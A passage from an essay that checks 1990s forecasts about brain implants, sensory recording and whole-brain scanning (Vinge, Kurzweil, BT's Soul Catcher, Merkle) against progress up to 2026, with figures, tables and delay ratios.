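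For a 1-megabit link, his "enormous web" would have to control at least 10,000 fibres separately, because each fibre carries at most 100 bits per second on Zheng and Meister's estimate. At the more typical 10 bits per second, it would have to control 100,000. A clump of fibres that an electrode excites all at once counts as one fibre.

Working implants have far fewer contacts. The Argus II, which sits on the retina, has 60 electrodes and lets users make out light, movement and large shapes. Baines reports that more than 350 people had received Argus implants when the manufacturer, Second Sight, ran out of money and stopped supporting them. Zheng and Meister called this approach "altogether unsuccessful" because every patient remained legally blind.

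That verdict came a year before the best result so far. In October 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on PRIMA, a chip 2 millimetres square with 378 light-sensitive pixels, which surgeons slide under the retina. It is for people who have lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector sends the picture to the chip in infrared light. Of the 32 patients assessed after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart, and the average gain was about 25 letters. Most of them used the device at home to read letters and words, relying on the camera's zoom. Without magnification, the 100-micrometre pixels limit sharpness to roughly 20/420, much worse than the 20/200 threshold for legal blindness in the United States.

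Even if each of the 378 pixels could switch on or off independently 30 times a second, the chip would deliver only about 11,000 bits per second, around a hundredth of the rate Vinge had in mind.

Implants in the visual cortex can help people whose optic nerve no longer works, but they are less advanced. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues described a woman, blind for 16 years, who had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. Stimulation made her see points of light, and with practice she could recognise some letters and the edges of objects. A wireless system from the Illinois Institute of Technology, first implanted in 2022, has 400 electrodes and also produces scattered points of light.

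Vinge's judgement about the visual route has held up well. The route has the capacity, but engineers still can't place huge numbers of electrodes precisely.

### Electronics that grow with an embryo

Engineers have now carried out part of Vinge's embryo proposal. He reasoned that sticking a grid into a developed brain "certainly won't do it", but that a grid present from the start might become part of the brain's wiring.

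Jia Liu's laboratory at Harvard reported the first half of this in *Nature* in 2025. A frog's brain begins as a flat sheet of cells, the neural plate, which rolls up into a tube and then swells. Liu's team laid a thin, stretchable mesh of electrodes on the sheet. As the sheet folded, it pulled the mesh inside, spreading the electrodes through the tadpole's brain in three dimensions without a needle piercing it. The main difficulty was that ordinary flexible electronics are far stiffer than an embryo and would damage it, so the team used a rubbery fluorinated plastic about as soft as the tissue. The mesh recorded single neurons while the brain formed, and the tadpoles developed and behaved normally. The team also tried the method in axolotls and newborn rats.

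Vinge also wanted to send information into the brain. He imagined giving developing brains access to "complex simulated neural structures", which might in the long run produce animals with extra senses and interesting intellectual abilities. Liu's tadpoles had recording electrodes but no connection to simulated structures, and they gained no new abilities. The experiment removes one objection to Vinge's proposal, that a brain could not grow around a device unharmed. It is still unknown whether a brain would use an artificial circuit it had grown up with, and results in tadpoles may not carry over to mammals in the womb.

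### A limit of about 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that a faster link would not be worth having for most purposes, because people themselves think and act at about 10 bits per second.

Psychologists have measured human performance in bits since the 1950s. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, William Hick found that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices, which implies that people process information at a steady rate, and Paul Fitts extended the method to hand movements. Zheng and Meister collected such measurements from a wide range of tasks. An expert typist at 120 words per minute produces 10 bits per second, and a listener following a lecture takes in about 13.

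People absorb information at about the rate at which they act on it, so slow fingers do not seem to explain the typist's low rate. The evidence comes from tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2 to the 65th power arrangements, and a record holder needed roughly 5.5 seconds to memorise one, which gives 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached 18 bits per second.

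The senses are far faster. The light-detecting cone cells of one eye can together transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second, so the brain discards all but about one part in a hundred million of what reaches it. Zheng and Meister can't fully explain this, but they suspect the cause is that we think only one thought at a time, a limit perhaps inherited from early animals whose brains only had to steer one body through one place.

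Musk has said that he founded Neuralink because fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They argue that people feel their inner life is much richer than anything they can say because they confuse the many thoughts they could have next with the one they will have. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead. For blind people they recommend a camera and software that describes the scene aloud, and for most paralysed people, voice commands.

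The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough estimate. The paper's own table includes 39 bits per second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and up to 50 for recognising objects. Some of the spread comes from how the bits are counted. The speech figure estimates the information in a stream of syllables, while the typing figure of 10 relies on English being predictable. But a fourfold error would hardly matter when the link is supposed to carry a megabit per second.

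A more serious complaint is that the tasks leave out unconscious processes. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The omission matters more for implants that help paralysed people walk than for those used to write e-mail, because walking over rough ground requires fast, unconscious corrections that a voice command can't supply.

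In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle accepts the low figure but rejects the conclusion. He runs Paradromics, which is developing high-data-rate implants, so he has an interest in the answer. His first point is technical and seems correct. An implant must record the brain in detail to extract a few bits of intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. Card's implant works this way, taking millions of readings for each word.

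Angle's other argument is about experience. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog, so each throw conveys one bit. A blind, paralysed player could take part by hearing "cat" and answering "left", but would miss everything that makes the game fun. Sighted people would not swap their eyes for a narrator, so Angle sees no reason to expect blind people to be content with one. This is a good argument for high-capacity visual implants as therapy, but it does little to support Vinge's larger hope, because richer vision doesn't make anyone more intelligent.

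Jiang notes that every measurement in the original case comes from people using ordinary bodies, so none of them can rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. Jiang doubts that such a stream runs orders of magnitude faster, and argues that the need for confirmation would also slow an implant down. An implant that reads more of the brain will also pick up words a person considered and rejected, so the person has to confirm which ones they meant. Software can save some of that effort by guessing ahead, but the person's approval still limits the speed. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador went further, telling Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get around the limit.

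A BCI user who communicated accurately at several times the speed of speech would prove them wrong. The fastest result in the table, 78 words per minute, is about half the speed of conversation, and a quarter of its words were wrong. The implant is still the bottleneck, and its performance could improve two- or threefold for patients before any limit in the brain mattered. A healthy typist who switched to the best speech implant of 2026 would lose more than half of the 10 bits per second that a keyboard provides.

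## Implants for healthy people: Kurzweil's 2020s and BT's 2025

In the 1990s, Kurzweil and researchers at BT forecast that healthy people would be using brain implants by the mid-2020s. Kurzweil expected implants to improve people's senses, memory and reasoning. The BT researchers expected a chip to record everything a person sees, hears, feels, smells and tastes, so that someone else could experience it.

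### What Kurzweil expected in 2009, 2019 and 2029

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicts that computers will move progressively closer to the body. In 2009 they are in clothing and jewellery, and in 2019 their displays are in glasses and contact lenses. In 2029 "a range of neural implants is becoming available" to enhance sight, hearing, memory and reasoning. By 2099 such implants are everywhere among people who still think with neurons, and people without implants cannot participate meaningfully in conversations with those who have them.

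The implants in the 2019 chapter are medical. In it, a few blind people have vision implants, many deaf people have hearing implants, and paraplegics routinely walk and climb stairs using nerve stimulation and robotic leg supports. The first two predictions were right, but the third was wrong because walking systems of this kind are still mostly limited to trials and rehabilitation clinics.

*'Human' machines*, a March 1999 review in The Christian Science Monitor, gave a much stronger version of the forecast for healthy people. It said that in the 2020s "most people will have neural implants" to improve their senses, memory, thinking and creativity. The reviewer had interviewed Kurzweil at his office, so the claim may come from that interview. The book's 2029 chapter gives it some support, because it predicts that cochlear implants, which deaf people already used in the 1990s, will by then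 be ubiquitous as two-way links to the computer network.

A few hundred healthy customers would fulfill the "becoming available" forecast, while the "most people" forecast would require more than four billion. The deadline for both is the end of 2029.

### The Soul Catcher

In 1996, BT's artificial life team at Martlesham Heath told the British press about its idea for recording a person's experiences. Brown reported in *Silicon souls* that the researchers hoped to record the electrical pulses that travel from the eye to the brain and store them on memory chips for playback in another person's brain. The team called the chip the Soul Catcher and talked about extending the recording to all the senses, which could let a new baby receive the recorded lifetime of a dead person.

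One member of the team told the press, "This is the end of death." He thought people would be able to relive other people's lives in "perhaps three decades", which gives 2026. Later retellings usually identify him as Chris Winter and give the date as 2025, a difference that hardly affects the verdict.

The BT engineers assumed that the capacity of memory chips would keep growing a hundredfold every decade, as it had for the previous twenty years. At that rate, capacity would grow a millionfold in three decades, from 64 megabits (8 megabytes) for a leading chip in 1996 to 8 terabytes in 2026.

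The industry came fairly close. In 2025 the Japanese manufacturer Kioxia fitted 8 terabytes into one package by stacking 32 chips. Each chip held about 256 gigabytes, 32,000 times the 1996 figure, or roughly 36-fold growth per decade.

But 8 terabytes is far too little for a lifetime of nerve signals. Spread over the waking hours of 80 years, it allows about 38,000 bits per second, which is enough for clear speech but much too little for good video. At the retina's estimated output of 10 megabits per second, a lifetime of waking vision takes about 2,100 terabytes per eye. An archive of that size is feasible, but not on a chip implanted in the head. The University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on everlasting memory crystal* (2024) gives a capacity of up to 360 terabytes for one glass disc, so a dozen discs could store the lifetime output of both eyes.

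Brown realised that storage was the least interesting problem, because a user could change the chip every year or even every day. He doubted that nerves carry raw data that means the same thing in any brain. The neuroscientist Doug Watt told him that emotion is part of nearly all experience and that memory depends on physical connections that differ between brains. Fraser Watts, a psychologist at Cambridge, pointed out that the brain continually sends signals back to the sense organs, so a recording from someone's optic nerve depends on where that person chose to look. Another person replaying the recording would try to look at something else, and the picture would not respond.

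These objections count heavily against transferring a whole life to a newborn, whose brain has none of the memories that gave the recorded signals their meaning. They don't rule out playing back some kind of sensation, because a brain can adapt to odd inputs. Cochlear implant users, for example, learn to understand speech from a couple of dozen electrodes.

### Counting the people with implants

Cochlear implants and brain stimulators are medical treatments. Over a million people had received cochlear implants by 2022, almost four decades after American regulators approved the first one. These devices stimulate the hearing nerve and don't touch the brain. Deep brain stimulators deliver current inside the brain to relieve Parkinson's disease and some other conditions. BCI Intel, an anonymous website that tracks the industry, puts the number of people with these and similar stimulators above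 200,000.

Far fewer people have had an implant that reads their intentions. Reporter.gr's *Οι επενδυτές στρέφονται μαζικά στα εγκεφαλικά εμφυτεύματα που διαβάζουν τη σκέψη*, a Greek summary of a September 2026 *Financial Times* article, puts the worldwide total at fewer than 200. The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people* reports a recent rise to about 150. Unzyme Laboratories cites the US Government Accountability Office for a figure of under 70, which looks like the older count. The totals also depend on whether they include people who had electrodes on the brain for only a few hours during an operation.

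| Device or developer | People | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implants | Over 1 million by 2022 | On sale since the 1980s |
| Deep brain and similar stimulators | Over 200,000 | On sale since the 1990s |
| NEO (Neuracle, China) | 36 before approval | On sale in China |
| Neuralink | 21 in January 2026 | Trials in four countries |
| Synchron | 10 | Early trials in the US and Australia |
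| ONWARD Medical | 7 | Trials |
| Paradromics | At least 1 | US permission for a speech trial |
| Precision Neuroscience | Dozens, for hours or days | US clearance for up to 30 days' use |

Academic trials, which usually use electrodes made by Blackrock Neurotech, account for most of the rest. In June 2025, when Neuralink had seven users, Neurotech Reports (2025) described the company as far behind Blackrock.

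Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing its device through blood vessels. Sacra, an investment research firm, counts six Synchron patients in the United States and four in Australia. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Paradromics permission to test its implant for restoring speech, according to Baines. Precision's electrodes lie on the brain's surface. Jasaun Knight, a 35-year-old American, had them in place for a few days around an operation for brain cancer, and told the *Financial Times* that moving a cursor by thought was like having a superpower.

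### The first approvals

On 13 March 2026 China's drug regulator approved NEO for sale. Reuters' *China approves market launch of brain-computer interface medical device in world first* (2026) called this the world's first approval of a BCI for commercial use. NEO's coin-sized unit sits in the skull, with eight electrodes on the tough membrane that covers the brain. When a paralysed person tries to close a hand, the software detects the attempt and inflates a glove that closes the fingers.

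Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*, relaying the Xinhua news agency, calls NEO a device for "hand motor augmentation". But only patients between 18 and 60 who cannot grasp objects because of a neck injury are eligible. They can use the system at home about a month after surgery. All 36 people who had received it by the time of the report could grasp somewhat better.

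The first patient outside a trial had the operation at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai on 13 July, according to Fudan University's *World’s First* (2026). The patient had been unable to grip since a car accident ten years earlier, and rehabilitation had stopped helping. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that some commercial health insurance already covers the device. A week after the operation, the Shanghai company NeuroXess announced that regulators had selected its own hand-movement implant for fast-track review (Qi, *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*, 2026).

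Whether NEO was first depends on the definition. In 2013 the FDA approved an epilepsy implant from NeuroPace that reads brain activity and delivers a pulse of current when it detects an approaching seizure. It is arguably more a part of the brain's circuitry than NEO is, but patients can't use it to control anything.

The PRIMA retinal chip has also reached the market. Science Corp, the company behind it, received European approval in July 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*). PRIMA came out of Stanford University research on retinal implants, which Kurzweil cited in his 2010 review of his own predictions as a technology that could also enhance normal vision. Sixteen years later, the vision PRIMA provides is still far less sharp than normal sight.

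### Has any healthy person been enhanced?

No company sells a brain implant to healthy people, and the only healthy people who have received one were experimenting on themselves. RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) concludes that no BCI on the market, with or without surgery, has been shown to reliably exceed normal human ability in real conditions.

In March 2002 surgeons in Oxford placed an array of 100 electrodes in a nerve in the left arm of Kevin Warwick, a healthy professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. He kept it for about three months. He used it to open and close a robotic hand, once from New York while the hand was in Reading. An ultrasonic sensor also sent pulses into the nerve, and he learned to use them to judge how far away objects were. His wife, Irena, had simpler electrodes in her arm, and they exchanged pulses. His earlier implant,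 in 1998, was only a radio tag that opened doors.

Warwick's distance sense worked, and it enhanced a healthy person three decades before Kurzweil's date. But it was crude and temporary, and the implant was in his arm rather than his brain. A buzzer strapped to the skin could have given a blindfolded person much the same information.

In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy, who was healthy, paid a surgeon in Belize to implant electrodes in his brain. The Week's *Neuralink and beyond* (2026) lists him among the few pioneers who developed implanted BCIs in the 1980s. His paralysed patients could not confirm which words they were trying to say, so he wanted recordings from someone who could speak. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, recovered, and collected several weeks of data before surgeons removed most of the hardware. The implant was for research and gave him no new ability.

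The artist Neil Harbisson, who was born seeing only in shades of grey, is a borderline case. An antenna fixed to his skull turns colours into vibrations that he hears through the bone. It lets him detect ultraviolet, which other people can't see. The antenna isn't connected to a nerve, although Griffith Review describes it as an "antenna-like implant leading to his brain".

### Memory implants

Kurzweil's claim about memory has the best experimental support, all of it from patients. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Patients then spend days in hospital waiting for a seizure, and many volunteer for experiments. The electrodes often reach the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events.

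In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California used such electrodes to test a memory prosthesis. A patient saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded neurons in two connected parts of the hippocampus and built a mathematical model that predicted firing in the second part from firing in the first. They fitted the model to trials in which the patient remembered correctly. On later trials, while the patient looked at a new picture, they stimulated the second part in the pattern the model associated with successful storage.

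Stimulation improved performance on this short-term task by 37%. In a later test of whether patients recognised the pictures, the improvement was 35%. Both figures are relative to each patient's performance without stimulation. Because epilepsy often damages memory, gains of this size may only bring patients closer to normal.

Results from other designs are smaller or mixed. In a 2024 study, Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues gave 14 patients fixed patterns of stimulation, each meant to help with one category of picture, such as animals or buildings. Stimulation made a marked difference in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, and in nearly 40% among people with impaired memory who were stimulated on both sides of the brain. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) stimulated a different area in 25 patients, only when brain activity suggested that they were about to forget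 a word, and recall rose by 15%. In a 2016 study of 49 patients, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found that stimulating the hippocampus and the neighbouring cortex without such timing made memory worse.

Carefully chosen stimulation can probably help some patients remember, at least during a hospital experiment. None of these groups showed that it works for years in daily life or helps anyone whose memory is already good.

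The technique is even further from a Soul Catcher. A memory prosthesis stimulates the hippocampus while it stores a picture, and the picture never leaves the patient's brain. The model is fitted to one person's neurons and would be useless in another brain. It also samples only a few dozen neurons, whereas BT's plan needed all the signals in an optic nerve, which has a million fibres. Neuralink's human implant has 1,024 electrodes, about a thousandth as many, and they sit in a part of the brain that controls movement.

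### Recording a life from outside

Cameras, phones and cheap storage now do much of what people might have wanted from the BT chip. Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, began digitising records of his life in about 2001, including his letters, phone calls and web pages, and wore a camera that took pictures automatically. Phones can now record sight and sound far better than any implant can, and a headset lets anyone watch the recording from the point of view of the person who made it.

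The recording leaves out touch, smell, taste and the wearer's thoughts. It contains everything in front of the lens, including things the wearer never noticed. But the viewer's own eyes and brain interpret the picture, which avoids the problem of feeding one person's nerve signals to another.

Brown anticipated this when he compared the BT plan with the novels of William Gibson, in which stars wear artificial eyes and share their lives with a paying worldwide audience. Apart from the surgery, Gibson's scenario is a good description of live-streaming. Brown thought the fiction was more realistic than the engineers' proposal because Gibson's artificial eyes work much more like television cameras than like optic nerves.

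### Verdicts

The delay ratios below count from 1998 for Kurzweil and 1996 for BT.

| Claim | Due | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision implants for a few blind people, hearing implants for many deaf people (Kurzweil) | 2019 | Met | 1.0 or less |
| Paraplegics routinely walk with nerve stimulation and robotic supports (Kurzweil) | 2019 | Missed | At least 28 ÷ 21 = 1.3 |
| Implants that enhance senses, memory and reasoning are becoming available (Kurzweil) | 2029 | Not yet due | None yet |
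| Most people have such implants (Kurzweil, as reviewed in 1999) | End of 2029 | Not yet due | None yet |
| A chip records everything a person senses (BT) | 2025 | Missed | At least 30 ÷ 29 = 1.0 |
| Other people relive the recording (BT) | 2025 | Missed | At least 30 ÷ 29 = 1.0 |

BT's ratios are low only because the deadline has just passed. Nobody has an implant that records even one sense in full. I would not count cameras as partly meeting BT's forecast, because it was about recording from the nerves.

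### Is Kurzweil late, or wrong?

Kurzweil's weaker claim could still come true on time. DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, said in September 2025 that he expected an otherwise healthy person to receive one of the company's implants within three or four years (2028 or 2029). Investment is also growing faster. According to Reporter.gr, BCI companies had raised more than $1 billion in 2026 by September, compared with $1.56 billion in the previous four years combined.

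The devices are improving too. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's own publications, reports that several participants now control a cursor about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that one did better than this in his first week. Neuralink also claims to have seen no serious side effects from the device. These are company figures, but they suggest that an implant could work as well as ordinary hands for at least one task.

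Implants have spread from patients to healthy people before. Noema's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* reports that the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the psychologist Gary Marcus compared brain implants to breast implants. Surgeons developed breast implants for cancer patients and people with birth defects, and healthy people later bought them too. If brain implants take the same path and the first enhancing model goes on sale in 2035, Kurzweil's delay ratio will be 37 ÷ 31, or 1.2, a respectable error for a forecast made in 1998.

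This defence doesn't work for the stronger claim. If the number of people with BCIs doubled every year from 200 in 2026, it would pass four billion around 2051, a delay ratio of about 1.7. No surgical device has ever spread that way. Cochlear implants work well and insurers often pay for them, but they took almost forty years to reach a million people.

Company plans have also been unreliable. According to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, Musk predicted in July 2024 that Neuralink would have about a thousand patients by 2026. It had 21 in January 2026. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* gives a figure of 26 by June, but Basenor sells accessories and I could not find the figure in a better source. Musk also said Neuralink would put its vision implant, Blindsight, into a person before the end of 2025, but the company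 has so far tested it only in monkeys. At the end of 2025 he promised "high-volume" production, which a competitor quoted in The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients as Elon Musk continues push* took to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands.

Surgery is a bigger obstacle for healthy customers than for patients. Someone who can't move or speak may reasonably accept a risk of bleeding or infection to control a cursor, but a healthy person would take the same risk for much less benefit. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that researchers still can't properly compare the risks of different designs, because the patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, long-term follow-up is incomplete, and few researchers have examined devices after removal. Tu advises against treating any type of implanted BCI as generally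 safe.

Nobody knows how long the devices will last either. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had used his implant for more than 9,000 hours by October 2026, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. That is about nine hours a day since his operation, even though some of the electrode threads slipped out of his brain within weeks. Nathan Copeland, the longest-term user of an implanted BCI, passed ten years in 2025. These results are encouraging for patients, but a healthy 25-year-old would want the implant to work for another fifty years, or would have to accept repeated operations. They would also depend on the manufacturer's continued support, as users of the Argus retinal implant did.

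Devices outside the body keep improving, and replacing one takes no surgery. A phone already supplies most of the extra memory that a healthy person might want from an implant, and its owner can put it down. In a mid-2010s survey cited by Noema, 72% of Americans were not interested in an implant that would improve their memory or mental capacity. Opinions could change once a product exists, but people would compare it with the phones and smart glasses available by then.

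Kurzweil later moved the date to the 2030s and changed the method to tiny robots in the brain. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of one of his later books, describes his hope of installing implants without surgery, using a technique that nobody has invented yet. He seems to accept that healthy people won't be eager to have brain surgery.

For Kurzweil's 2029 forecast to come true, a company would have to offer healthy people an implant that makes them see, remember or reason measurably better. Seo's healthy volunteer would not fulfil it, because controlling a cursor by thought improves none of these abilities. Arbaugh's implant only reads his intended movements and sends them to a computer. Any AI he uses runs there as it would for anyone else, although Vance, in *The Merge*, writes of AI "fused right into" his brain. Kurzweil may be off by only a few years on implants for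 controlling computers, but no company has yet tested a candidate product for improving memory or reasoning in healthy people.

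## Scanning a whole human brain: Merkle's 1989 estimate

Brain implants record from a few thousand neurons at most, while uploading would need a map of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain and the synapses between them. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (November 1989), Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, examined how to make such a map. He concluded that the technology available in 10 to 20 years could do it for about one billion dollars.

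Merkle's paper came out a few weeks before the 1990s began, but its forecast was for 1999 to 2009, and it contains detailed arithmetic that most 1990s forecasts lack. It is unclear how much 1990s writers on uploading relied on it. Kurzweil, who predicted that an entire brain would be scanned between 2020 and 2025, described a different method.

Merkle's forecast depended on somebody providing the billion dollars and building special-purpose hardware, and nobody did. The fair test is whether a project with that budget could have finished by 2009. He was more cautious in his abstract, where he put the complete analysis "only a few decades away".

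### Merkle's calculation

Merkle planned to cut a preserved brain into slices and photograph them with electron microscopes, which show much finer detail than light microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 100 nanometres across, a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. He reckoned that a microscope could reliably pick out the outline of such a fibre if it resolved a tenth of that width, so he divided the brain into cubes 10 nanometres wide, called voxels. A cubic micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) contains a million voxels, and a cubic centimetre contains 10¹² cubic microns. For a brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres, that gives:

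1,350 × 10¹² × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹ voxels

The microscope counts the electrons that pass through each point. They arrive at random, so the count is typically off by about its own square root. To measure each voxel to one part in 128, Merkle needed 128 × 128, or about 16,000, electrons. He tripled that number because his slices were to be a micron thick, or a hundred voxels. He would photograph each slice from 300 angles and have a computer reconstruct the interior, as a hospital CT scanner does. The total dose came to 4.8 × 10⁴ electrons per voxel, or 6.2 × 10²⁵ for the whole brain.

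That many electrons carry about 10 million coulombs of charge. Spread over three years, that is a current of a tenth of an ampere. A good electron microscope of the 1980s could deliver a tenth of a milliampere, so Merkle would have needed 1,000 of them. At half a million dollars each, they would have taken up half his budget.

The brain would be cut into about 70,000 slices, each 14 by 18 centimetres. The slices would move continuously under the microscopes, and each microscope would photograph a new 100-micron-wide square every 2.4 milliseconds. The beam would move with the slice to prevent blurring.

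Computing was the biggest obstacle. Merkle allowed 10,000 operations per voxel, which would have cost $340 billion at the time. He assumed computing would become a hundred times cheaper every decade, so the cost would fall to $3.4 billion after ten years and $34 million after twenty.

| Item | Merkle's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 electron microscopes | $500 million |
| Cutting and handling the slices | $7 million |
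| Digitising the images | $62 million |
| Storing the finished map | Up to $200 million |
| Computing, after 20 years | $34 million |

These add up to about $800 million. At the ten-year price for computing, the total would be over $4 billion, so by Merkle's own figures the project would have come within budget only from about 2005. The list includes no money for people to check the results, because he expected software to trace the neurons by itself.

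Merkle thought the raw image, at about 10²² bits, would be too big to keep. Computers would analyse the pictures as they arrived and save only a "stick figure" of each neuron, recording its branches and synapses. He allowed 100 bits for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, which made the finished map about 100,000 times smaller than the raw image.

### From a worm to a cubic millimetre of cortex

Only one complete connectome existed when Merkle wrote. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues had published the wiring of C. elegans, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons and about 7,600 connections. Their Cambridge laboratory had already bought a giant computer to do the tracing when the biologist Gerry Rubin arrived as a student in 1971. Rubin recalled in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team took about two years to realise the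 computer was nowhere near powerful enough. They instead printed the images on photographic paper and traced the neurons by hand with coloured markers.

Merkle recommended starting with a small brain, such as a fruit fly's, because it would raise nearly all the software problems of a large one. Researchers did choose the fly, but took 35 years to map its whole brain. They first mapped simpler animals and parts of the fly's brain. SciTechDaily gives about 3,000 neurons for the brain of a fly larva, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* gives 25,000 neurons and 21 million connections for a 2020 map of half an adult brain.

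In October 2024 a team led from Princeton published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, from a female with 139,255 neurons. Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain* reports that the team used more than 7,000 slices of the brain, and Neuroscience News' *First Full Brain Map of Adult Fruit Fly Created* reports 21 million images. Software did the first tracing, and Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues, who described the map in *Nature*, estimated that correcting the tracing took 33 person-years.

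Later maps include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced one for a male fly, and the finished version followed in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, report that it contains more than 166,000 neurons. According to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, the work took about four years, and university researchers had completed a map of a female earlier in 2026. The 300 million connections are more than five times the count for the 2024 brain. Most of the difference probably comes from how connections were counted, because a single release site in a fly usually faces several receiving neurons.

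Nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain. The largest finished pieces are about a cubic millimetre, the size of a grain of sand. *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023) dates the human piece to 2021. A surgeon had removed it from a woman with epilepsy. The mouse piece followed in April 2025. More than 150 scientists worked on it for seven years, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. They also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos. The magazine's figure of 200,000 neurons includes supporting cells, and only about 80,000 are neurons.

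| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Image data | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | About 7,600 | Photographic prints | Over a decade of tracing by hand |
| Female fly brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | About 100 terabytes | 33 person-years of corrections |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | Over 166,000 | Over 300 million | Roughly 160 terabytes | About four years |
| Cubic millimetre of human cortex, 2021 | About 16,000 | 150 million | 1.4 petabytes | Corrections to a small part only |
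| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | About 80,000 | 523 million | 1.6 petabytes | Seven years, corrections to a small part only |

A petabyte is a thousand terabytes. The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain.

The first vertebrate brain to be mapped completely will probably be that of a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) said that researchers had imaged several of these brains, traced the neurons with software and were proofreading the results. A year later, the Portuguese-language article *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* still described the zebrafish connectome as under construction.

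In 2023, a Harvard-led team began a five-year, $33 million project to map the mouse hippocampal formation, which helps turn short-term memories into lasting ones. Januszewski says the project aims to map 10 to 15 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain, which would produce about 25 petabytes of data.

### The cube Merkle expected in a decade

In the nearer term, Merkle thought that "perhaps a decade" of considerable effort would produce fully automated analysis of a cube of complex brain tissue 100 microns wide (a thousandth of a cubic millimetre).

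Researchers reconstructed neurons in a block as large as Merkle's cube before they could fully automate the tracing. In 2013 Moritz Helmstaedter and colleagues published a reconstruction of 950 neurons in a block of mouse retina slightly larger than the cube, but students had spent about 20,000 hours tracing the neurons.

The best date for the automated version is 2018, when Michał Januszewski and colleagues at Google and the Max Planck Society described in *Nature Methods* software that traced the neurons in a block of zebra finch brain measuring 96 by 98 by 114 microns. On average, it followed a nerve fibre for 1.1 millimetres before making a mistake. Merkle allowed about ten years for this and it took 29, a delay ratio of 2.9. A stricter scorer could say the target has still not been met, because the branches of one neuron often add up to many millimetres and researchers still correct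 such tracings before relying on them.

### Which of Merkle's assumptions held

His estimate of the data was close to modern estimates. The raw image of 10²² bits is 1.25 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), and Januszewski wrote in 2023 that a human map could need as much as one zettabyte. Multiplying the mouse sample's 1.6 petabytes by the 1.35 million cubic millimetres in a human brain gives 2.2 zettabytes. The figures are similar because microscopists still use about the resolution he chose. The researchers cut the mouse sample into about 25,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick, and photographed them at about 4 nanometres per pixel, so their voxels have roughly two-thirds the volume of his.

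Merkle wanted thick slices because thin ones are fragile and numerous, but most laboratories that cut slices now make them tens of nanometres thick and accept that some will tear. At 40 nanometres, a human brain would need about 1.75 million slices, 25 times as many as he planned. The closest anyone has come to scanning a whole human brain this way is BigBrain, which Katrin Amunts and colleagues published in 2013. Its 7,404 slices were each 20 microns thick, and its three-dimensional image has a resolution of 20 microns, much too coarse to show a synapse.

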